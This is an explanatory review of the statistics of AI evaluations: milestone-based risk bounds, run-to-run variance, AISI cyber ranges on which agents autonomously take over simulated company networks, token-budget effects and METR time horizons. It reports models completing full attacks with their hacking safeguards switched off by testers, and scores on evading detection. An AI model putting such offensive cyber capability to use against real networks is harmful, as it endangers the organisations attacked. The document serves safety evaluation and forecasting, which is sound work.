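Eshra and colleagues avoid extrapolating by breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose 10% of prompts lead to replies longer than 1,000 tokens, 10% of those replies exceed 2,000 tokens, and 10% of those exceed 4,000. The chance of a reply longer than 4,000 tokens is then 0.1%, but the tester only has to estimate rates of 10%. At each stage, the method generates new prompts similar to those that led to the longest replies. It estimated the chance of extremely long replies with as few as 200 evaluations. But the probabilities apply to artificial prompts that a formula produces, and Eshra and colleagues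 caution against reading them as rates in real use.

### What ten failures at each milestone can certify

Some dangerous tasks are too long for an agent to complete even once in a test. Testers may then divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each one, and let it try a few times. If it fails every time, the results put an upper bound on its success rate at each milestone. The risk in use also depends on how many attempts the agent makes and what it loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much these two factors affect the risk.

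Their example has four milestones and ten failures at each. They ask how many attempts an agent can make, at 97.5% confidence, before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%. An attempt is one try at one milestone. The answer is up to 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed.

After 40 failures and no successes, the usual upper bound on the agent's success rate p is 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or about 0.088, assuming p is the same at every milestone.

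If failures reset progress, the agent needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006. In B attempts, such a sequence can end at any attempt from the fourth to the last, so there are B − 3 places for it:

chance of completing the task ≤ (B − 3) × p⁴

The chance of four successes in a row stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. That limit is slightly too low, and a computer-assisted proof raises it to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the chance of that is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven.

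If an agent has a small chance p of passing each of a task's k milestones, its chance of completing the task within B attempts is about Bp^k if failures reset its progress and (Bp)^k/k! if they don't. Doubling the number of attempts at a four-milestone task doubles the risk with resets and multiplies it by about 16 without them. To certify a risk of at most 0.01% over a million attempts, a tester would need to see about 1,200 failures with resets and 16 million without. An agent that can save its work at only some milestones falls between these extremes.

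All these limits assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in use is never higher than in the tests, whatever has happened earlier. This assumption can fail if the agent learns from its mistakes or if a hidden cause affects several attempts. Suppose a practice network is badly configured on 5% of days. On those days, an agent passes both milestones of a task at the first try, and on other days it never passes either. Tests on separate days would put each milestone's success rate at 5%. If the successes were independent, the agent would complete the task in two attempts only 0.25% of the time, but it does so 5% of the time. The calculation also leaves out shortcuts that skip a milestone. You can't tell from a record of failures from prepared states whether any of these problems exist.

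### How much do scores vary between runs?

Testers often run an agent once on each task and report the share it solves. Bjarnason and colleagues checked how stable that share is by running coding agents ten times with each of twelve combinations of model, supporting software and settings. Within a combination, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose its most likely token, did not remove the variation. One agent still scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can slightly alter a model's probabilities, and one different token changes the context for every later token. The temperature can also affect the average score. A second agent solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0.

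Two runs on the same problem typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. In one pair at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then differed in whether to "search" for a piece of code or "check" the source code. After "search", the model looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. After "check", it looked through a whole directory and succeeded.

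The number of runs a tester needs depends on the size of the difference to detect. Let σ be the standard deviation of an agent's score between runs, and δ the true difference between two agents. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

n ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ²

runs of each agent. The median σ in these experiments was 1.5 points, so a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs and a difference of 1 point takes 36. A developer who reports a gain of 2 points from one run of each agent may have measured nothing but luck.

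The variation between runs also helps show how an agent's successes are spread across tasks. The variance of a single-run score is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, divided by the number of tasks. For an agent with a pass@1 of 34.4% on 500 problems, the standard deviation would be 2.1 points if the problems were equally hard and zero if it always solved the same ones. The real agent with that pass@1 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so its variance was about half the maximum. This puts it between the steady and the erratic model, as its scores over five attempts also suggest.

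### More runs or more tasks?

Repeated runs give a more precise score for the tasks in the test, but they add no new tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, which Milletarì and Kundu published in November 2026, separates the two sources of error. It arranges tests in three levels: scenarios such as retail or banking, tasks within each scenario, and repeated runs of each task. For M tasks drawn at random from a scenario, with N runs of each, the variance of the average score is

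variance = τ²/M + q/(MN)

Here τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and q is the average of p(1 − p). Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra tasks shrink both.

Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the difference with 20 simulated tasks, each run 20 times. The average score is 0.48, with a standard error of 0.073. A tester who treated the 400 results as 400 separate tasks would get a standard error of 0.025, almost three times too small. More runs of the same tasks would make this underestimate worse.

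For the agent with a pass@1 of 34.4%, τ² and q in the formula are both about 0.11. With ten runs, its average on those 500 coding problems has a standard error of about 0.5 points. As an estimate for similar problems outside the test, the same average has a standard error of 1.6 points, and more runs could not reduce it below 1.5. The 1.6 and 1.5 figures assume that the 500 problems are a random sample, which benchmark designers rarely provide.

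Milletarì and Kundu applied the method to Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training by reinforcement learning, using five business scenarios with about 100 tasks each. Pass@1 rose in all five by 3.9 to 14.5 points, and each gain was several times its standard error. These averages hid losses on many individual tasks. In the banking scenario, which had the largest gain, the model's observed success rate rose on 69 tasks, fell on 28 and stayed the same on 7.

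With more attempts, the trained model's advantage was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost vanished at pass@20. Pass^k, the chance of succeeding on every attempt, improved more noticeably. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve, without greatly expanding the range of those tasks.

This convergence is partly arithmetic, because pass@20 barely changes on tasks the model already solves fairly often. If training raises the success rate on a task from 20% to 90%, pass@1 gains 70 points and pass@20 gains about one. But on a task the model almost never solved, an increase from 0.1% to 10% would raise pass@20 from 2% to 88%. If training had produced many gains of this second kind, the two versions' scores would probably not have been so close.

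## Do cyber-attack tests show gradual progress or a sudden arrival?

Long tasks cost too much to repeat hundreds of times, so testers of dangerous abilities often have only about ten runs per model. Because they have so few, they record how far each run got as well as whether it succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, does this with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent tries to take over without human help. On AISI's best-documented range, the progress score rose for a year and a half, while no run succeeded until April 2026.

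That range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI left a vulnerable route through it and divided the route into 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the route. The agent starts with access to the network, faces no defenders and is not penalized for setting off alarms.

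### Steps completed and attacks completed

Both scores depend on the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and generate in one run, so the table lists results for each budget separately. The averages at 10 million tokens come from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The results at 100 million tokens come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, except those for the later version of Mythos Preview, which come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

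| Model | Average steps, 10 million tokens | Average steps, 100 million tokens | Full completions, 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 9.8 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | – | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | – | – | 6 of 10 |

Reading 1.7, 9.8, 16 and 22 as one series would exaggerate the progress between models, because the rise from 9.8 to 16 came from giving Opus 4.6 ten times as many tokens.

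The two scores differ in shape because finishing, like an exact match on a long answer, requires every step to go right. Suppose all the steps are equally hard and an agent gets past each one with probability p before its tokens run out. Its progress ends at the first step it can't pass, so

average steps = p + p² + … + p³²

chance of finishing = p³²

| p (one step) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.99 |
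|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 4.0 | 8.7 | 15.3 | 21.7 | 27.2 |
| Chance of finishing | 0.1% | 3% | 19% | 44% | 72% |

When p rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the average number of steps completed more than doubles, but the chance of finishing the attack rises by only 3 percentage points, and ten runs would probably still include no completed attack. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.975 adds 13 steps to the average and 41 percentage points to the chance of finishing.

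Under this formula, a model that averages 16 steps has a 21% chance of finishing, and one that averages 22 has a 46% chance. AISI observed 0 completions in 10 runs for the first and 3 in 10 for the second. Ten runs are too few to reject the formula, since a model with a 21% chance of finishing would fail all ten 9% of the time. But both results are below the predicted rates, as one would expect if the later steps are harder than the earlier ones.

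### What a count of steps leaves out

The human time estimates also suggest that the later steps are harder. Among the seven models released up to February 2026, the best single run reached step 22. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress* estimates that a human expert would need about 6 hours to get that far and 14 hours to complete the whole range (AISI's later estimate is 20 hours). At that pace, the first 22 steps would take an average of about 16 minutes each, and the last ten about 48 minutes each. The run completed 69% of the steps, but those steps account for only 43% of the estimated human time.

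A count of steps also stops at the first obstacle, even if the model could have completed later steps. GLM-5.2, whose parameters anyone can download, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* cautions that such a result can't show whether the model lacked a hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

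Two models that stall at step 12 of a 32-step attack both score 11, even if one could handle all 20 later steps and the other could handle none. If each then improves just enough to pass step 12, the first model's score jumps to 32 and the second's rises to 12. A partial score can therefore jump too, so a forecaster can't conclude from a low one that a completed attack is far away.

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before the industrial equipment. The failure was therefore poor evidence about its skill with that equipment.

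The average number of steps can rank models in the opposite order from the number of completed runs. If one model finishes three runs in ten and stops at step 5 in the rest, it averages 13.1 steps. A model that always stops at step 20 has a higher average but never takes over the network. The first model is the greater concern for a defender who cares only about complete takeovers, and the second for one who cares about how far an intruder usually gets.

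The average for Mythos Preview probably hides a split like this. Its three completed runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps in its ten runs, so the other seven averaged about 18, not far above the 16 that Opus 4.6 averaged. An obstacle somewhere after step 16 that only some runs got past would produce this pattern. About four fifths of the gain over Opus 4.6 came from the three completed runs, so the steps metric no longer gave an independent, smoother view of progress.

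### How much can ten runs show?

Completion is easier to interpret, but ten pass-or-fail runs give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and 26% to 88% for six in ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also finished 3 of 10 runs, could be better or worse than either version of Mythos Preview.

Even the first appearance of completed attacks is weak evidence if we compare only two models. Given three successes in twenty runs, chance would give all three to the same model 21% of the time. For the two versions of Mythos Preview, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 3 against 6 about 37% of the time. Only the difference between 0 for Opus 4.6 and 6 for the later Mythos Preview is hard to attribute to luck, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about 1% of the time.

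GPT-5.4 also failed all ten of its runs at 100 million tokens, and four other models each failed all five of theirs, so AISI had 40 failures in all before the first success. If all 50 runs had been equally likely to succeed, there would have been only a 0.6% chance that all three successes belonged to Mythos Preview. This is good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't establish that the improvement was sudden, because the earlier models' success rates could have been rising without producing a completed run.

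The average number of steps uses more information from each run, but it is also imprecise here. Even if Mythos Preview's seven unfinished runs had all stopped at the same step, the standard error of the model's average would be about 2.2 steps, and the usual 95% interval would run from 17 to 27 steps.

### The token budget as a second threshold

A model can also fail because the test ended too soon. On The Last Ones, raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens increased the average number of steps completed by up to 59%. The person running the attack needs no special skill to raise the budget. The 59% figure matches the increase for Opus 4.6, from 9.8 to 15.6 steps.

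*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress* found that progress grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, with Opus 4.6 completing about six more steps for every tenfold increase. If that rate continued, Opus 4.6 would need nearly 400 times as many tokens to average all 32 steps. AISI estimates that a run with 100 million tokens costs about $85, so each longer run would cost around $32,000. Even that estimate could be too low, because the late steps are harder. Mythos Preview completed the attack with no increase in the budget.

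A test can record completions only if its token budget is large enough. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have missed the arrival of completions, recording none for Opus 4.6 or either version of Mythos Preview.

Shorter tasks show the same effect. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, gave models 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled.

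AISI warns that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, an average gain of 5.4 points each time the token budget doubles. At that rate, it would reach 20% at about 14 million tokens. If a policy required stronger safeguards at 20%, the developer could report a result above or below that threshold by changing only the token budget.

#### Why longer tasks need more tokens

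*More compute, more capability* traces part of this effect to the length of the tasks. AISI took 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. For each one, it found the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to succeed and compared that number with the time a skilled person would take. The relationship is a power law:

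tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^β, with β between about 0.7 and 1.0

Here c is a constant. Doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens needed by 1.6 to 2. The longest task that a budget can cover grows as budget^(1/β), so ten times as many tokens would cover tasks 10 to 27 times as long.

A low budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, even if the model has the skills for them. The power law may also explain why success rates rise steadily with the budget. If task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget covers about the same number of additional tasks.

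The exponent is uncertain. AISI reports considerable variation around the trend, and its rule of thumb is steeper than the fitted law: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. From one minute to one hour, an exponent of 1 would give a 60-fold increase in tokens, but the rule of thumb gives roughly a thousandfold increase. The data also include only tasks that some agent solved, so they leave out long tasks that needed more tokens than the tests allowed. This could make the exponent look too low.

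A larger token budget also doesn't give a model every skill it needs for longer tasks. When AISI raised the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time grew only about sevenfold, from 2 hours to 14.

#### Which models and tasks benefit

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of larger token budgets across seven benchmarks. Exceeding the usual budget raised scores by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but by only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks whose usual budget was already large. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within the usual budget. On some benchmarks, including the hacking tests, most models were still improving when the tokens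 ran out.

On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the later Mythos Preview had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability. Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it was completing most of the steps, and a finished run can't gain any more. A flat curve can therefore mean that a model is stuck or that it is close to the maximum score.

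McFadyen and colleagues also split progress between model generations into parts. On 71 short hacking tasks, newer models solved harder tasks ("reach"), solved them in a larger share of runs ("reliability") and used fewer tokens. Reach has a built-in cut-off, because a task counts only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task in each run would meet that cut-off 8% of the time, one with a 30% chance 47% of the time, and one with a 50% chance 81% of the time. Older models may have occasionally solved some of the tasks that only newer models seem able to solve.

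### Zero Energy

By the end of 2026, AISI had a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its security controls are stronger than those of The Last Ones and, unlike that range, it has no deliberately planted route, so a model has to find its own way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

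Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in Constantin's title comes from the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault.

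Twelve successes in twelve runs put the true success rate above 78% at 95% confidence, and eleven in eleven put it above 76%. If Sol also had twelve attempts, its rate would be below 22%. The odds of success would then have risen at least twelvefold between Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the small number of runs can't explain the difference.

The gap between the models tested might explain some of the difference in results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes Sol as OpenAI's cheaper line, so the two models aren't neighbours in one series. AISI also acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

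A time limit would also have changed the results. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded in at most 5 of its 11 runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in at least 6 of its 12. Time and cost show the improvement between those two models, which the completion rate hides completely.

The test conditions made the attack easier. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, as *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also notes, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started as intruders already inside the network. According to Thesis9, the test network is also smaller than most company networks and has no real users or cloud systems,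 which leaves fewer ways in but less to search.

These conditions limit what the result implies about real companies. But Sol probably had the same advantages, in which case they do little to explain the difference between the models. AISI says the results support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of the two Astra models' hacking abilities.

### Did partial scores give warning?

Average step counts on The Last Ones showed gradual progress, but they were a poor guide to timing. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the best average rose by 8.1 steps in the 18 months from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6, or about 0.45 steps a month. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. At the earlier pace, reaching 22 would have taken another 13 months, but Mythos Preview did it in two. Progress at 100 million tokens may already have been faster, since newer models make better use of large budgets, but GPT-4o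 had no runs at that budget for comparison.

Partial scores gave less warning of a full completion on Cooling Tower. The most recent models in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress*, which covers releases up to February 2026, averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the attack's seven steps and never got past the third. A few months later, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. The earlier scores showed that models had begun to make progress, but gave little sign that one would complete the attack so soon.

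AISI had no earlier results on Zero Energy to extrapolate from, because these three models were the first it tried there. Partial credit is also harder to define in a network without a planted route, since there is no fixed list of steps to count. The nearest substitute is to test the skills separately. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol already averaged 94% on short network-attack tasks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. On avoiding detection, they scored 51% and 52%.

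Scores like these would have shown that Sol could do most parts of an attack, but not how close it was to combining them. Because errors compound over many steps, a modest gain on short tasks can accompany a large gain on a long attack.

AISI had more of this evidence than almost anyone else, and the result still surprised it. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", and Thesis9 reports that AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside it, with a separate score for each. A model that can't break in will then no longer score zero on later steps it could have completed.

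## What does measuring capability as task length change?

A count of completed steps describes one attack, so it can't be used to compare a model's hacking with its ability to debug a program or train a classifier. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which puts all such tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs for each. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon describes how hard the tasks are, though agents usually finish them several times faster than people do.

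### From human times to a horizon

METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this was the case for 29% of the 228 tasks. Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

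METR next fits a curve to each model's results. The curve assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log h − log t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. At t = h the right side is zero and p is one half. For an invented model with a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 1, the formula gives:

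| Task length | 7.5 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 8 hours | 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% |

This model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the general formula:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With the 50% horizon fixed at 2 hours, the slope makes a large difference to the others:

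| Slope β | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 1 | 30 minutes | 13 minutes | 73 seconds |
| 0.6 | 12 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 seconds |

### Room to keep growing

If the slope β stays the same, doubling the horizon adds 0.69 × β to the log-odds of success on every task. A time horizon is therefore close to a log-odds scale expressed in units of time, and it has no ceiling. With a slope of 1, models with horizons of 8, 16 and 32 hours succeed on 89%, 94% and 97% of one-hour tasks. A test of only one-hour tasks would show gains of 5 and 3 percentage points, although the horizon doubled both times.

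In March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months.

| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
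|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | Mostly software | 50% | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| AISI's calculation from METR's data | Software | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| METR, November 2026 | Largely software | 50% | 3.6 months | 10 times |

AISI's 4.7 months and METR's 4.2 months are the fairest comparison, since both are for 80% success and start in late 2024. Leaving out a single model can move AISI's estimate to anywhere between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the two figures hardly differ. AISI made its estimate before it tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both did much better than the trend. It's therefore unclear whether hacking horizons still grow more slowly than software horizons do in METR's latest estimate.

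At METR's latest doubling rate, the time horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours in 2.6 doublings, or about nine and a half months. METR's 2025 paper gave a main range of mid-2028 to mid-2030 for that milestone, but allowed for early 2027 if the faster recent trend continued. Extrapolating much further is risky. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fits four growth curves to METR's results about equally well, but their forecasts diverge. With steady doubling, the horizon would reach 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033, while with a curve that speeds up, it could do so as early as mid-2028.

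### Steady doubling against a fixed task

Suppose a dangerous task would take a person 16 hours, and the best model has a horizon of 4 hours. The model is two doublings away, which would take just over seven months at 3.6 months per doubling. A forecaster who had watched the horizon grow from 2 to 4 hours, and expected it to gain another 2 hours every 3.6 months, would predict almost 22 months.

The success rate on 16-hour tasks can also seem to jump, depending on the slope:

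| Months | 0 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 10.8 | 14.4 | 18 | 21.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon (hours) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Success, slope 2 | 0.4% | 2% | 6% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| Success, slope 0.6 | 16% | 22% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

With a slope of 2, success rises from 6% to 80% in under eleven months. With a slope of 0.6, which is closer to METR's fits for some recent models, it rises by 6 to 10 percentage points per doubling.

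However, these are averages over many tasks of the same length, and results on a single task can still switch abruptly. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts all had the same result in 83% of the model-task pairs they examined. They would expect about 60% if attempts were independent and the odds of success depended only on task length.

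Forecasters who expect time horizons to double can still underestimate the pace. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, one doubling short of the forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the prediction much too conservative, but warned that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

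### Does an extra hour always mean the same thing?

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated from the data how difficulty varies with length. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes and was close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

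This affects the horizons of GPT-4-era models most and the overall trend less. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), better than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. So METR's chart may track general ability on its tasks well, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising in a straight line for tasks that take days or weeks.

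Human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. But if every task took twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double and the doubling time wouldn't change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors of a plausible size could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the doubling time as well as the horizons.

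A model's time horizon depends heavily on the mix of tasks used to measure it. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. METR's tasks are also self-contained, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than to what someone who already knows the project could do.

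Progress on checkable tasks may not carry over to work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of such work from the November report. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure therefore can't be applied to AI research as a whole.

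### Running out of long tasks

Testers need tasks both shorter and longer than the 50% point to locate it. METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the number taking at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31. No task took more than 30 hours. By May, when it added Mythos Preview, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on this suite were unreliable. Its November report uses harder tasks.

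The suite has so few long tasks that a handful can determine a model's measured time horizon. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite, but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR excluded publicly available tasks. Most of the gap came from a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did especially well. Anthropic, its developer, told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

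A time horizon has no upper limit in theory, but the longest tasks in a test suite limit the horizon it can measure. AISI had only six tasks of 8 hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Its success never dropped, so its horizon couldn't be located.

When long tasks no longer constrain the fitted curve, failures on easy tasks influence it too much. METR demonstrated this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved. The original failures had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves changed the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a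 factor of 2.

Another definition can fail even more badly. Some researchers define the horizon as the task length at which a model's success-rate curve crosses people's, which also falls on longer tasks. If the two curves are nearly parallel, a small change in either moves the crossing a long way. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from such a calculation for Claude Opus 4.5. That horizon is about 844,000 years, but it drops to 35.9 minutes if better-motivated people would do twice as well on the longest tasks.

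### Is 50% reliable enough?

A user who needs dependable work will care more about the 80% horizon than the 50% horizon. METR publishes both. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) cites those for GPT-5. The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 is calculated from percentage changes in METR's note on modelling.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
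|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 10.3 |

Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes, so progress looks either rapid or almost absent depending on which one is used. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the first three come from the older suite. METR also corrected a fitting error in March 2026 that had generally lowered 80% horizons, so part of the widening gap may be due to the method.

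*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a different curve, in which the success rate halves each time task length increases by a fixed amount. An agent would follow this curve if it had a constant chance of failing in every minute of human work. On that curve, the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times the 80% horizon, which is close to the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but far below the ratios for the two Opus models.

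Critics argue that the 50% horizon makes models look more useful than they are. According to Epoch AI, a model with an hour-long horizon may not automate much shorter jobs, partly because the horizon depends on the reliability required. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. An extrapolation of METR's results put the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours in September 2026. By Naam's ratios, the companies' own data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

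That gap is too large to ignore, but the 26.7 hours is an estimate based on another index of ability, not a METR measurement. Some real requests may also be impossible to fulfil. If 15% were, a model would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 1, this would cut its 80% horizon by 75% but its 50% horizon by only 30%.

Moss thinks METR overstates the 80% horizons themselves about tenfold because its method ignores differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. Other analyses don't support a correction that large. Most of the alternative curves that METR tried raised the 80% horizons of recent models, by up to 100%. Nguyen and Fithian's main statistical model allows for differences in difficulty, and for the strongest AI models its curves nearly match those from a simpler version of METR's method.

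Asked for horizons at even higher reliability, such as 99%, METR says it couldn't measure them accurately. It would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. METR also notes that its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and expects the same at higher levels.

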